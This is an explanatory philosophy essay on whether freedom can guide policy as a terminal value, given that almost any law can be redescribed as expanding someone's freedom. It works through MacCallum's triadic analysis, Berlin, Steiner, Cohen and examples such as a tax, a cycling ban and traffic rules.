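# Freedom as a terminal value, and the objection that almost any policy can be described as expanding it

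## The claim that freedom cannot guide choice by itself

Freedom, in its social and political sense, concerns how far people can act and live as they choose without others preventing, controlling or ruling them. Political philosophers generally use "freedom" and "liberty" interchangeably. Free will is a separate subject, which concerns whether people's choices are really their own. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin (1969) wrote that almost every moralist in history has praised freedom, and that the word is so porous that it seems to allow almost any interpretation.

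Nearly every law frees somebody from something. A noise ordinance frees the neighbours from loud parties, and repealing it frees the hosts from the police. The objection is that even if freedom is worth having for its own sake, a government that sets out to expand it has to consult its other values before it can tell which law to pass.

### Terminal and instrumental value

A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake, and not only for what it brings about. An instrumental value is something a person values as a means. Philosophers more often write "intrinsic" than "terminal", but "terminal" is common in writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Terminal Value*, JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek define a terminal value as an ultimate goal or end in itself. The psychologist Milton Rokeach also used the word "terminal", for a list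 of life goals that includes freedom.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains the difference by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, and that is good perhaps because it pleases them. Eventually the answers have to reach something that "just is" good, from which everything earlier in the chain gets its goodness. The same questions can be asked about freedom. Someone who thinks it is good to lift a curfew may say that people will earn more and enjoy their evenings, in which case she values freedom as a means. Or she may say that it just is good for people to decide for themselves when to leave the house. William Frankena's list of intrinsic goods, which the entry reproduces, includes freedom alongside life, knowledge, friendship, peace and many others.

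The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the distinction formal in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. His example is a woman with pneumonia whose sibling must decide whether to give her penicillin. There are two outcomes, and the sibling assigns each a utility, a number for how good it is: 1 if the sister lives, 0 if she dies. Each action makes each outcome more or less probable. With penicillin she lives with probability 0.9, without it 0.3. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over the outcomes, of utility times probability:

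- penicillin: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- no penicillin: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

So the sibling gives the penicillin to save the sister's life, which is the terminal value and is represented in the utilities. The instrumental value of penicillin comes entirely from the probabilities, and it would disappear if the sibling came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia. Yudkowsky mentions freedom only in passing, as something a gun rights advocate might value either terminally or instrumentally.

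This gives a fairly exact definition, on which a value guides choice if, once the facts about each option are known, it ranks at least some options above others. A legislator who cares about freedom needs to know what a law will do, just as the sibling needs to know what penicillin does, and this is not a defect in the value. The value also does not have to rank every option. Suppose a government can pass a certain tax, not pass it, or lock up all its citizens for no reason. Freedom might rank locking everyone up last without ranking the other two options against each other. It would still guide some choices, and how much the objection matters would depend on how many real policy choices resemble the choice of whether to pass the tax.

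### Negative and positive freedom

Berlin distinguished two senses of freedom. Negative freedom is the area within which a person can act without interference from other people. Positive freedom is self-mastery or self-government, and concerns who or what controls a person's actions. Someone can have one without the other. A liberal-minded despot might leave his subjects a great deal of negative freedom but no share in government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) describes a driver who is free only in the negative sense, because nobody obstructs her but her craving for cigarettes makes her drive to the tobacco shop when she wants to catch a train. Some authors also use "positive freedom" to mean the real ability to do things, which is a different idea.

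### Ann and Ben

Suppose a law taxes Ann 1,000 and gives the money to Ben.

One can call this a loss of freedom. The state takes money that Ann would have spent as she liked, and will penalise her if she refuses. Other people's actions have left her unable to buy things, visit places and support causes that she otherwise could have.

The law can also be called a gain in freedom. Before it passed, the shopkeeper or the police would have stopped Ben if he had tried to leave a shop with a coat he could not pay for. Now he can pay and they will let him go, so other people would block fewer of the things he might try to do.

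Both descriptions use the negative sense of freedom, so the conflict does not come from switching between Berlin's two concepts. The reasoning about the coat follows an argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on liberty that, in a market economy, how much money people have is a very reliable guide to how far others will stop them from doing things. Berlin was more cautious, and thought poor people would call their poverty a lack of freedom only if they believed human arrangements had caused it.

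Berlin's remark that "a sacrifice is not an increase in what is being sacrificed" cannot settle the case. It implies that if Ann gives up freedom for the sake of equality, she has less freedom, and that calling the result "economic freedom" confuses two values. But Berlin spoke of an absolute loss of liberty where the sacrifice does not materially increase the individual liberty of others, and the two descriptions differ on whether the tax increases Ben's liberty.

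The legal philosopher Gerald MacCallum held that every claim about freedom involves a person who is free, an obstacle, and something to do or become. Redescription means changing one or more of these while still describing the same policy truthfully, so that a restriction sounds like a gain in freedom or the reverse. In this case, the speaker changes the person.

### The argument in steps

The objection runs as follows.

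1. Almost any policy has a true description on which it adds to someone's freedom, and another on which it takes some away.
2. No definition of freedom excludes enough of these descriptions without borrowing from other values.
3. No way of adding up the gains and losses avoids such borrowing.
4. So "expand freedom" selects policies only with the help of other values.
5. A value that needs this help is not the terminal value doing the work.

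The phenomenon in step 1 is familiar to lawyers and philosophers. John Rawls argued in his theory of justice that a society may restrict liberty only for the sake of liberty, a rule that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart criticised. Course notes from Pomona College on their dispute use defamation law as an example. One could say that this law restricts speech to protect the liberty to live without defamation. Rawls's rule would then permit the law, but it would also permit every other restriction, because "anything could be described as 'liberty' in this way". The notes recommend saying instead that the law prevents a harm.

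That recommendation is also the natural reply to the whole objection. Perhaps people can describe any policy as expanding freedom, but they need not, and a decent definition of freedom would stop them. Step 2 is meant to answer this reply. On a moralised definition, only wrongful interference reduces freedom. This rules out one of the two descriptions of the tax, but only after somebody has decided whether Ann has a right to the 1,000, which is a question about justice and property. A definition that counts every case of one person physically preventing another from acting doesn't require that decision, but it allows both descriptions. Critics suspect that every definition either relies on other values or excludes too little. Two examples cannot prove this, and defenders of freedom have other definitions to offer.

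Suppose, then, that Ann's loss and Ben's gain both count and have to be added up. If the unit is money, the sum is −1,000 + 1,000 = 0, and no transfer of cash can ever expand or reduce freedom. But 1,000 might open far more to Ben, if he is poor, than it closed to Ann. If we give Ben's money three times the weight, the total becomes 3 × 1,000 − 1,000 = 2,000 in favour of the law. If we chose that weight because a winter coat matters more than a second holiday, then a judgement about needs decided the answer, and calling the result an expansion of freedom only restated it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry raises the same worry about weighting options by their importance, which is that the idea of overall freedom may then add nothing to the idea that people should have the freedoms that are valuable. Some theorists propose to measure the available actions without such weights,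 and if they succeed, step 3 is false.

Step 1 covers "almost any" policy, not all of them, so step 4 follows only for the policies it covers. A rule against blue shirts, adopted for no reason, seems only to reduce freedom, though a determined speaker could say that it frees people who hate blue from having to see it. The more policies there are with no serious case that they expand freedom, or none that they reduce it, the more often freedom can guide choice by itself.

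Step 5 seems the most doubtful of the five. A hedonist, who holds that only pleasure is good for its own sake, must also weigh Ann's annoyance at the tax against Ben's relief, and he may have no idea how. Nobody would conclude from this that he does not value pleasure, so it is unclear why freedom should be judged more harshly. The critic can answer that the hedonist lacks a measurement of the thing he values, whereas someone who values freedom weighs Ben's options against Ann's by appealing to other things, such as health, dignity, and the importance of a warm coat. If those supply every weight, it is hard to see what freedom contributes, and much of the dispute is about whether they do.

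### How strong a conclusion

People who make this objection do not all draw the same conclusion from it, and the conclusions need different evidence.

The mildest version of the claim, which hardly anyone disputes, is that the word "freedom" is open to abuse. In a 1962 television interview, reprinted in the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin listed "freedom" among the words everyone favours and added that some of the world's worst tyrannies had been undertaken in its name. His essay describes one way this happens. A ruler divides each subject into a "real", rational self and a lower, passionate self, announces what the real self wants, and then forces the subject to do it. By the ruler's account, the subject has been free all along. But people also abuse "justice" and "happiness", and Berlin could call this a trick only because he thought "freedom" had a proper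 use.

A stronger conclusion is that the goal is indeterminate, meaning that even an honest person with all the facts cannot tell which policies expand freedom. Steps 1 to 4 are meant to support this conclusion. If they succeed, there is often no answer to questions such as whether the tax on Ann expands freedom.

The strongest version of this claim is that freedom has no value of its own. Jeffrey Friedman defends it in *Freedom Has No Intrinsic Value* (2013) without relying on the objection that almost any policy can be described as expanding freedom. He argues against liberals who treat freedom of action as an end in itself, pointing out that anyone who makes a deliberate choice uses her freedom as a means to whatever she hopes to achieve. That is a fair description of someone deciding how to spend her money, but it does less to show how a legislator should think about her, and something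 can be both a means and an end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on liberty, Ronald Dworkin and the later Rawls also denied that freedom is valuable as such, though they cared a good deal about particular liberties. They understood "more liberty" as shorthand for an adequate list of these liberties, chosen on the basis of other values.

A value is not worthless just because it is indeterminate. A father may love his two children for their own sakes and have no way to say which he should help first. Car keys, by contrast, are easy to count but have no terminal value.

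Informal arguments often shift between these conclusions. In one online exchange, a writer claims that freedom is only instrumentally valuable, but then argues for the much milder claim that people reject useful restrictions because the word "restriction" makes them think of dictatorships. Commenters noticed that the writer hadn't supported the first claim. Elsewhere, a participant says that freedom is never terminal, because anyone who digs a little can explain why it matters in the particular case. Another finds it reasonable to treat freedom as terminal or nearly so, and connects it with pursuing one's own goals rather than someone else's and with roaming free instead of living in a cage. A critic could reply that these are the real terminal values. The most useful contribution is a thought experiment about a law that permits you everything you would ever want to do and nothing more, which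 would leave you satisfied but not free. Asking whether you would have lost anything is a good test of whether you value freedom for its own sake.

Treating freedom as the only terminal value, rather than one of several, creates a serious difficulty. A legislator who cares only about freedom, and cannot use it to rank the tax against its absence, has no other basis for deciding. Berlin wrote that the freedom of some must at times give way to secure the freedom of others, and that if freedom is a sacred, untouchable value, there can be no principle for deciding when. He held that freedom is an end in itself but not the sole, or even the dominant, criterion of policy. Societies make children go to school and forbid public executions. He called both of these curbs on freedom, and thought them justified because ignorance and cruel pleasures are worse than the restraint.

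On a view like Berlin's, other values may settle whether to impose the tax, and that is no problem for the view. The objection still has some force, because if there were always freedom on both sides in amounts that nobody could compare, the other values would decide every case alone. A defender therefore needs some cases in which freedom decides the matter. One candidate is the state's choice between giving Ben the 1,000 in cash and giving him exactly the food and clothing he would have bought with it. Ann pays the same either way, and Ben eats and wears the same things. Anyone who prefers the cash only because it leaves Ben more options is using freedom to rank the two policies. The critic will ask whether they would still prefer it if it were certain that Ben would never want anything else.

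## How almost any policy can be described as adding freedom

To test step 1 of the objection, we need to know what a claim about freedom must contain before we can judge whether it is true. Gerald MacCallum gave an answer in *Negative and Positive Freedom* (1967) that has strongly influenced later philosophers and also helps explain why it is so easy to describe almost any policy as adding freedom.

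### A relation between three things

MacCallum held that talk about the freedom of an agent makes sense only as talk about a relation between three things. He wrote it in roughly this form:

- *x* is (or is not) free from *y* to do, not do, become or not become *z*.

Here *x* is an agent, such as a person. *y* is a constraint, restriction, interference or barrier that could prevent the agent from acting. *z* is an action, or a condition of character or circumstance. "Maria is free" is incomplete because it leaves out *y* and *z*. A complete version is "Maria is free from legal restrictions to marry whom she likes", and one can find out whether that is true.

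The political theorist Felix Oppenheim had already defined freedom as a three-place relation, but only for one view of what the agents and obstacles are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, MacCallum's contribution was to leave all three places open, so that the formula would fit every rival view. Some people would call the driver free even though her craving for cigarettes makes her miss her train, because they count the craving as part of her and see no outside obstacle to her going wherever she might want to go. Others would call her unfree because the craving stops her rational self from carrying out its plan. MacCallum would say that they share one concept of freedom and disagree about what a person is and what can get in a person's way. He compared this to saying that an apple is to the left of an orange and that the apple's seeds are to the left of the orange's seeds,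 where "to the left of" means the same thing although the objects differ.

Everyday claims about freedom often leave out who is free, what they are free from, or what they are free to do. "Free beer" leaves out who is free. MacCallum took it to mean that people are free from the ordinary restrictions of the market to drink the beer without paying. "Smith is free to leave the country" leaves out the obstacle. The speaker probably means that no law stops Smith, but he may have promised someone to stay, be kept by his job, or have no money for the ticket. We can't tell whether the claim is true until we know which of these obstacles the speaker has in mind.

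"Freedom from hunger" is harder to interpret because it doesn't say what people would be free to do. MacCallum preferred to read it as a claim that people should be free from certain agricultural, economic and political conditions to get enough food, rather than that they should simply be without hunger, in the way that a sky can be free of clouds. He imagined a man on a diet who likes feeling hungry because it reassures him that he is losing weight, and another man on a hunger strike. When Franklin Roosevelt and his fellow orators called for freedom from hunger, they wanted a world in which those conditions would not keep people hungry who were trying to avoid it. They did not want to stop these two men from going hungry.

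Berlin rejected the formula. In a reply that The Open University reprints in its teaching material, he wrote that a man struggling against his chains need not aim at any further state or know how he will use his freedom. The Open University treats this as a counterexample to MacCallum, but it seems weaker than that, because MacCallum's claim was about what makes talk of freedom intelligible, not about the prisoner's plans. A prisoner with no plans still cannot walk, stretch or leave. If the chains had never stopped him from doing anything, it would be odd to say that removing them freed him. Berlin was right, though, that *z* can cover an enormous range of unlisted actions, and that someone can want the whole range without wanting any particular action in it.

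### How to redescribe a policy

MacCallum thought people had long exploited the looseness of the word "freedom". He wrote that disputes about the nature of freedom are best understood historically as attempts by opposing parties "to capture for their own side the favorable attitudes attaching to the notion". Partisans link freedom as closely as possible to the other benefits they expect from the policies they support, and link the lack of freedom to whatever they dislike. MacCallum thought the disputants were often confused, and he warned against assuming that the other side is never sincere.

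He gave no instructions for redescribing a policy, but his formula supplies them:

1. Choose a person who can do something under the policy that she could not do before.
2. Choose the obstacle that used to stop her and that the policy removes.
3. Choose the action that this opens to her.

The resulting sentence describes the policy as adding freedom. One can describe the same policy as reducing freedom by naming a person it restricts, the new obstacle, and the action that obstacle prevents.

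The table applies this to the tax that takes 1,000 from Ann and gives it to Ben, and to a town's ban on cycling in its park.

| Policy | Person | Obstacle | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Ben | The shopkeeper and the police | Leaving a shop with a coat | Gain |
| Tax | Ann | The tax office | Spending the 1,000 on a trip | Loss |
| Cycling ban | An old man with a stick | Bicycles coming at him | Walking the length of the park | Gain |
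| Cycling ban | A commuter | The park wardens | Riding to work through the park | Loss |

All four descriptions can be true together. Each leaves out somebody, and that is most of what makes it persuasive.

Sometimes the speaker can describe a policy as adding to the freedom of the same person it restricts. Suppose the tax law also promises Ann 1,000 if she ever becomes as poor as Ben. The speaker can then say the law frees Ann from the danger of destitution, so she can leave a steady job and open a bakery. Or suppose the commuter walks in the park with her small daughter on Sundays. The ban stops her from doing one thing on weekdays and lets her do another at the weekend.

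A speaker can also choose which obstacle to name. MacCallum asked whether a man in locked chains is unfree because of the chains or because he lacks a key. Either answer seems fine, so a speaker can often name something present or something missing, whichever sounds better. Someone defending the tax can mention the police who would have stopped Ben or the money he didn't have, although whether poverty is itself an obstacle to freedom depends on the definition.

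Writers can also define the person who is free more narrowly or more broadly. MacCallum observed that some count only the rational part of a human being as the real person, while others include her family or her nation. On the broader view, a nation that makes its own laws after independence might count as freer, even if its new government imprisons more of its citizens than the old one did.

### Being free and being without

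If every use of "free from" counted, step 1 would be trivially true. One could say that the tax has freed Ann of 1,000, meaning only that she no longer has it. Any change leaves somebody without something, so any change would add to freedom in this sense.

A rough test separates real redescriptions from these verbal ones. A redescription is real if we can describe the action without mentioning the obstacle, and the obstacle was stopping someone from doing it. A noise ordinance frees neighbours to sleep, because loud parties stop them from sleeping and we can describe sleeping without mentioning parties. "Freedom from hunger" also passes on MacCallum's reading, because bad harvests and bad governments stop people from getting food.

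People who hate blue could walk down the street before the rule against blue shirts, and they still can. The shirts prevented something only if we describe the action as walking down the street *without seeing blue*. This description includes the supposed obstacle in the action, and one could do the same with anything that anybody dislikes. The case would be different for someone so terrified of blue that she couldn't leave the house, because going outside is an ordinary action that she could not do before. Whether a terror counts as an obstacle to freedom is a further question.

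The test is open to dispute because philosophers disagree about what counts as stopping someone. In *Is Liberty Possible?* (1981), the lawyer Charles Fried wrote that drought, sickness and tigers threaten a man's welfare but not his liberty, while a thief threatens his liberty directly. He reasoned that liberty concerns how people treat one another, and a tiger has no attitude toward the person it attacks. On this view, a vaccination programme that lets people go back to work would not add to their liberty unless somebody had spread the disease.

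According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political philosopher Hillel Steiner counts people as unfree to do something only if other people's actions make it physically impossible. By this definition, a robber who says "your money or your life" does not make you unfree to refuse, though he would make you unfree to do many other things if he killed you.

This definition weakens both descriptions of the cycling ban. The old man could already have walked among the bicycles if he had accepted the risk, so the ban adds little to his freedom. The commuter can still ride through the park and pay the fine, but she can't also spend that money on lunch. Ian Carter, another theorist of freedom, uses this point to explain how a law can reduce someone's freedom by removing combinations of actions, even if the forbidden act remains possible. So the ban may still both add and remove freedom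 under a strict definition, but the gain and loss look different and may be much smaller.

In a passage that MacCallum quotes, Berlin discussed colonial peoples who want recognition and a higher status. If every change in social position that a person welcomes counts as an increase in his liberty, Berlin wrote, the word may become "so vague and distended as to make it virtually useless". But in the next lines he conceded that the craving for status is very close to the desire to be an independent agent.

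MacCallum thought Berlin was too quick to treat the colonial case as a confusion of liberty with status. People might believe themselves freer under local tyrants than under a kind foreign administration, perhaps because they regard rule by their own people as self-rule. In their claim to be freer, the agent is then the people as a whole, the obstacle is the foreign governors, and the action is making laws. The claim passes the test if one accepts that a people can be an agent. But it doesn't show that any particular citizen has become freer, which is probably what worried Berlin.

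### Changing the meaning of the word

Some claims that a policy expands freedom work by changing what "freedom" means. In *Persuasive Definitions*, Charles Stevenson (1938) observed that many words have both a descriptive meaning, which settles what they apply to, and an emotive meaning, which carries approval or disapproval. A persuasive definition changes the descriptive meaning and leaves the emotive meaning more or less as it was.

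Stevenson's first example is the word "culture". He imagines a community that calls people cultured if they have read widely and know the arts, and that has come to admire such people. Then somebody who cares more about imagination announces that the real meaning of "culture" is imaginative sensitivity. The speaker is trying to get his listeners to admire different people, without telling them anything new about the people they used to call cultured.

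Someone might similarly define true freedom as doing one's duty. Conscription would then free the conscripts by definition, even if it removed no obstacle. An opponent cannot accept this without giving up her own use of the word "freedom". A critic of the tax, by contrast, can accept the sentence about Ben and the coat. She can agree that Ben is now free to leave the shop, in the same sense that Ann was free to keep her money, and object only that the sentence leaves Ann out.

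Step 1 needs descriptions like Ben's, which keep the old definition of freedom. If it relied on new definitions, one could answer the whole objection by asking people to stick to the old one. The boundary between redescribing a policy and redefining freedom isn't perfectly sharp, since someone who insists that only the rational self is a person comes quite close to the latter. But the descriptions of the tax and the cycling ban don't depend on such an ambitious claim.

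### Policies that resist

Many policies can truthfully be described as a gain in freedom. Governments mostly adopt policies that somebody wants, and people often want a policy because other people are preventing them from doing something. Such policies make up a great deal of law, including property, labour, planning and pollution law and most of the criminal code.

Some laws have purposes other than expanding freedom. Suppose a law forbids digging up the unmarked graves of people with no living relatives. Its supporters think the dead deserve respect, and it is hard to find anyone whose freedom the digging restricted. The natural defence of this law, like Berlin's defence of compulsory schooling, does not appeal to freedom.

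But a speaker determined to describe a prohibition as adding freedom can point to the people who enforce it. Before the rule against blue shirts, a police officer who grabbed a man because of his shirt would have committed an assault. The rule removes that legal restriction, so she is now free to arrest people in blue. This even passes the test, because one can describe grabbing a man by the arm without mentioning the law of assault. The same trick works for the warden who guards the graves, and for almost any prohibition with a penalty.

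Exceptions to this pattern require a restriction that nobody has to enforce. Suppose a government blows up the only footbridge to an uninhabited island for no reason and then forgets about it. Apart from the crew who were allowed to demolish the bridge, nobody can do anything they couldn't do before. Conversely, suppose a gate on a public path is padlocked and everyone has lost the key. Sawing off the padlock lets people through and doesn't seem to stop anybody from doing anything.

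It is close to literally true that almost any policy can be described as adding freedom, if every gain counts, however small or unpleasant. It is much less true if only gains that a sensible person would take seriously count. Nobody hesitates over the blue shirt rule because of what it does for the police. The objection is troubling in the many cases like the tax, where substantial freedom is both gained and lost.

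The critic can still ask why we are entitled to ignore the officer's gain. If we ignore it because it is too small to matter, we need a way to measure it. If we ignore it because nobody should have that kind of power over other people, we have made a moral judgement about which freedoms to count.

### The sheep and the wolf

Abraham Lincoln dealt with a far more serious case of this kind in a speech of April 1864, during the American Civil War. In his parable, a shepherd drives a wolf from a sheep's throat. The sheep thanks him as its liberator, and the wolf denounces him for the same act as the destroyer of liberty. Lincoln was talking about slavery, and he remarked that the sheep was black. He went on to say that thousands were leaving bondage every day, which some people hailed as an advance of liberty and others lamented as its destruction.

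Lincoln blamed the disagreement on the word "liberty". Just before the parable, in Teaching American History's *Address at a Sanitary Fair*, he said that the world had never had a good definition of it. Some people use the word to mean that each man may do as he pleases with himself and the product of his labour, while others use it to mean that some men may do as they please with other men and the product of other men's labour. Lincoln said that these were two incompatible things with the same name.

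On MacCallum's analysis, the sheep and the wolf could also share a definition of freedom. It is true both that the sheep is now free from the wolf to go on grazing and that the wolf, blocked by the shepherd, is no longer free to eat the sheep.

A non-moralised definition of freedom uncomfortably implies that emancipation took some freedom away from slaveholders. Many people would rather say that the power to command others was never freedom, and a moralised definition would let them. But one can also accept that slaveholders lost some freedom and deny that this gives anyone a reason to keep slavery, because a person can lose a freedom without being wronged. Slaveholders lost the ability to control nearly everything other people did, and those people gained control of their own lives. A defender of freedom as a guide to policy will want to call this an enormous increase in freedom, and for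 that she needs a way to compare the slaves' gain with the slaveholders' loss.

### One person's freedom at another's expense

Jeremy Bentham argued in *Principles of the Civil Code* that the law cannot give one person a right without imposing an obligation on somebody else. It gives a person property in a piece of land by obliging everybody else not to touch what grows there. Each obligation turns previously permitted acts into offences. Bentham concluded that the law cannot protect anything, whether life, reputation, property or liberty itself, without restricting liberty.

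Bentham still gave liberty a role in judging laws. Every coercive law restricts liberty, he wrote, so there is always one reason against it, and whoever proposes the law has to produce a weightier reason in its favour. He would look for that reason in another value, happiness.

This works as long as we call the benefits of a law something other than liberty, such as security. But Bentham himself listed liberty among the things the law protects. A law against kidnapping restricts what kidnappers may do and lets everyone else go where they please. If both are effects on liberty, then liberty gives us a reason to pass the law as well as a reason not to, and the presumption no longer favors only one side.

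Bentham also thought that legislation takes some liberty from each citizen and gives him rights in return, rather than simply taking from one group to give to another. In his view, a government comes closer to perfection as its citizens gain more rights and give up less liberty. For example, a law against kidnapping takes away people's liberty to kidnap, but most of them gain far more from the right not to be kidnapped.

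Property law is less even-handed, because it can leave someone with many obligations and almost no property. The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale made this argument in 1923 in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*. Property law restrains everyone except the owner, who can lift the restraint for anyone who will pay or work for her. In Hale's view, a government that only enforces property rights is still deciding whom to restrain.

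### One plot of land

Suppose Ann and Ben live next to a field that nobody owns. Ben grazes his goat there. Ann wants to plant potatoes, but the goat would eat the shoots. The government is considering a law that would give Ann the field.

Suppose a law would let Ann grow potatoes on land where Ben grazes his goat, by having the police remove Ben and the goat. Ann's friends can say that the law expands freedom by protecting property, while Ben's friends can say that it restricts freedom by keeping him off land he has always used. Doing nothing is no more neutral, because Ben's grazing would then stop Ann from growing potatoes.

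Fried reports an old objection that the concept of liberty means nothing until we specify the social background it is supposed to help us judge. Here that background would include who is entitled to the field. Fried worried that liberty is not an independent concept if we can't say what belongs to a person without first deciding how things should be distributed. But the two descriptions in the last paragraph don't mention entitlements, and the police would remove Ben whether or not the field ought to be Ann's. We need to know about entitlements only if we want to say that one of the two losses isn't really a loss of freedom.

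Now suppose that only one person can use the field on any given day. If Ann owns it, she can use it seven days a week and Ben can't use it at all. If they take turns, one of them gets four days in a week and the other gets three. The total is seven however the law divides them. Steiner believed that something like this is true of freedom in general. His Law of Conservation of Liberty, in *An Essay on Rights*, holds that there can be no absolute gain or loss in individual liberty.

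Steiner argued that new inventions do not make people freer overall, because they also create new things that people are unfree to do. People in classical Athens could not fetch a beer from the refrigerator. We can, but our neighbours will stop us if we try to fetch one from theirs. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights* (1996) extends the example to home brewing. If we all start brewing beer at home, every bottle that I become free to fetch is one that my neighbour becomes unfree to fetch, so the total gain is zero. Steiner confirmed to the reviewer that he thought new options always come with an equal increase in what the reviewer called "unoptions".

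This claim is far stronger than step 1. It implies that every policy brings both gains and losses of freedom and that these always cancel out, so no policy can expand freedom overall and the only remaining question is who should have it. The reviewer points out that this suits Steiner's theory of rights, because if the total can't rise, nobody can justify invading one person's liberty by claiming to increase the total.

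The reviewer was not convinced. One of his arguments responds to Steiner's observation that Boris Becker and John McEnroe were both free to compete at Wimbledon in 1990 but could not both have been free to win. The reviewer considers conceding instead. In a match between them, they could not both have conceded, but as long as neither did, nobody was preventing either from doing so. So two people can have the same freedom at the same time, even if they could not both use it.

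Similarly, while nobody owns the field, either Ann or Ben could get there first on any morning. If we count each day once for every person who could have used the field that day, the weekly total is fourteen days. Giving the field to Ann cuts it to seven.

Counting like this can miss a lack of freedom that people share as a group. The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that each worker might be free to escape the working class by starting a successful business, but only because most workers will not, since there isn't room for all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that each worker can be free while sharing in a collective unfreedom. A government could therefore truthfully tell every worker that the way out is open, while a union could truthfully say that workers as a class have no way out. They would again be choosing different agents, with the government referring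 to each worker separately and the union to all workers together.

A second difficulty for the constant total is that many actions take longer than a day. Potatoes need about a hundred days with no goat in the field. While the field is open to everybody, Ann may never get a crop. If she owns it, she can grow one, and if the law divides it in half, she and Ben can each grow potatoes on their own side. The number of days in the season is the same in all three cases, but the number of people who can bring in a harvest goes from none to one to two. And if the government puts a high wall with no door around the field, Ann and Ben lose the seven days a week they had between them, and it is hard to see who could have gained those days.

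### Driving on one side of the road

Rules of coordination are the best evidence that a law can restrict everybody and still leave them all freer. In MacCallum's example, which is roughly of this kind, Smith lives in a small town where cars have the right of way and there are no pedestrian crossings. The town then paints some crossings and requires pedestrians to cross only there, but cars must stop for anyone on a crossing. The regulation restrains Smith, who can no longer legally cross where he likes, but it also frees him from the duty to give way to cars. MacCallum saw nothing paradoxical in saying that a restraint has made Smith free, as long as one says what he is free from and what he is free to do.

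But the drivers have lost their general right of way, so the crossings partly transfer freedom from drivers to pedestrians. A rule that everyone must drive on the right is a clearer example because it treats every driver alike.

Suppose two cars are approaching each other on a road with room for two, and there is no rule. Each driver picks a side at random. If they both keep to their own right, or both to their own left, they pass. Otherwise they meet head-on and have to stop. Whichever side a driver picks, she has a 1/2 chance of getting through. With the rule, and assuming that the other driver obeys it, her chances are:

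- keeping right: up from 1/2 to 1
- keeping left: down from 1/2 to 0

Both drivers can now be sure of getting home, and neither gained this by making the other less free. The example is therefore strong evidence against the idea that more freedom for one person always means less for someone else.

It does not refute step 1, because the rule still stops people from driving on the left, which might inconvenience a postman whose letterboxes are all on that side. MacCallum noted that people who deny that something is a real restraint often argue that the activity it prevents is too minor to count. They would have a point here, since most drivers care about arriving and hardly any care which side of the road they use.

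The critic can point out that this explanation appeals to what drivers care about, and that adding up the chances gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 without the rule and 1 + 0 = 1 with it, as Steiner would have predicted. The defender can reply that this is a strange way to add, because the driver can reliably get to the other end of the road only with the rule. She could then go to work, visit her mother or leave town for good, so we can see that the rule has opened up a great deal without knowing which of these matters to her.

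If the defender is right, then valuing freedom gives us a reason to have a rule about which side of the road to drive on, but no reason to prefer left or right. Many other rules both coordinate people and divide something between them. Traffic lights let cars from two roads use the same junction without blocking each other, but every second of green for one road is a second of red for the other. Valuing freedom might well give a town a reason to install the lights without showing how long each light should stay green.

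## Whether a stricter definition of freedom solves the problem

If the word "freedom" is used loosely, a tax, a cycling ban or a set of traffic lights can increase some people's freedom and reduce other people's. Under a stricter definition, some of these gains and losses might not count as changes in freedom. Step 2 of the objection denies that this will help, because any definition either allows too many policies to be described as expanding freedom or excludes them by relying on another value, such as justice. Philosophers have defended five main kinds of definition, which differ on whether taking 1,000 from Ann and giving it to Ben makes either of them freer.

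### Non-interference

On Berlin's negative definition, a person is free to the degree that other people do not interfere with what she does. Interference that would happen if she tried something also counts. Otherwise a prisoner who never tried his cell door would count as free to leave.

A stricter definition counts only other people's conduct as an obstacle to freedom. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if you lock someone in her house, she is unfree to leave, but if a snowdrift blocks the door, she is merely unable to. This definition rules out the claims that a sea wall makes a town freer by keeping out floods and that forcing a man to do his duty frees him. It still allows the claims that a police officer gains freedom when he may grab men in blue shirts and that a slaveholder loses freedom when he may no longer beat his slaves.

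It is harder to say how closely the obstacle must depend on what somebody did. *Freedom and its Distribution* (Schmidt 2013) describes a man in a room whose door opens only from the outside. The wind blows it shut while the janitor who should have been checking it is away on a private errand. Nobody meant to trap the man, but he still seems unfree to leave, so counting only intentional obstacles would be too narrow. But counting every obstacle that somebody's action helped to cause seems too broad. In another of Schmidt's examples, a falling leaf bounces off a street lamp and lands under a man's foot. He slips, breaks his ankle and can't play tennis. If every such obstacle counts, the people who put up the lamp have made him unfree to play.

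Some philosophers, including David Miller, count only obstacles for which somebody is morally responsible. This gives sensible answers about both the janitor and the lamp, but applying it to the janitor requires knowing what the janitor's duties were, so this version relies on moral judgement, as predicted in step 2. Two theorists of negative freedom, Hillel Steiner and Matthew Kramer, prefer the causal version, which requires no moral judgement, but they must accept its odd result about the lamp.

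The state will take Ann's 1,000 deliberately and regardless of her wishes, so she loses freedom on all of these versions. Whether Ben gains any depends on whether his poverty was a lack of freedom.

### Money and the train to Glasgow

Cohen, in *Freedom and Money*, sets out the view that it was not:

- Interference by other people reduces a person's freedom, but a lack of means does not.
- Someone without money lacks means, and does not for that reason face interference.
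- So poverty is not a lack of freedom.

People on the political right often add that government's main task is to protect freedom, and conclude that this task does not include relieving poverty. Berlin and Rawls rejected this conclusion but accepted that poverty is not a lack of freedom. Rawls held that poverty affects only the worth of a person's liberty. In a passage that Cohen quotes, Berlin said that a poor man is free to rent a room in an expensive hotel but lacks the means to use this freedom. An economic system might have deprived him of the freedom to earn money, but that would be a different freedom.

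Cohen attacks the second premise. He imagines an able-bodied woman who is too poor to visit her sister in Glasgow. She can board the train, but the conductor will put her off because she has no ticket. If she walks out of a department store with a sweater she hasn't paid for, someone will stop her and take it back. In both cases other people interfere with her, and they wouldn't if she had the money to pay. Strong muscles might also help someone get past a guard, but they have other uses, whereas Cohen thinks the whole point of money is to remove this kind of interference.

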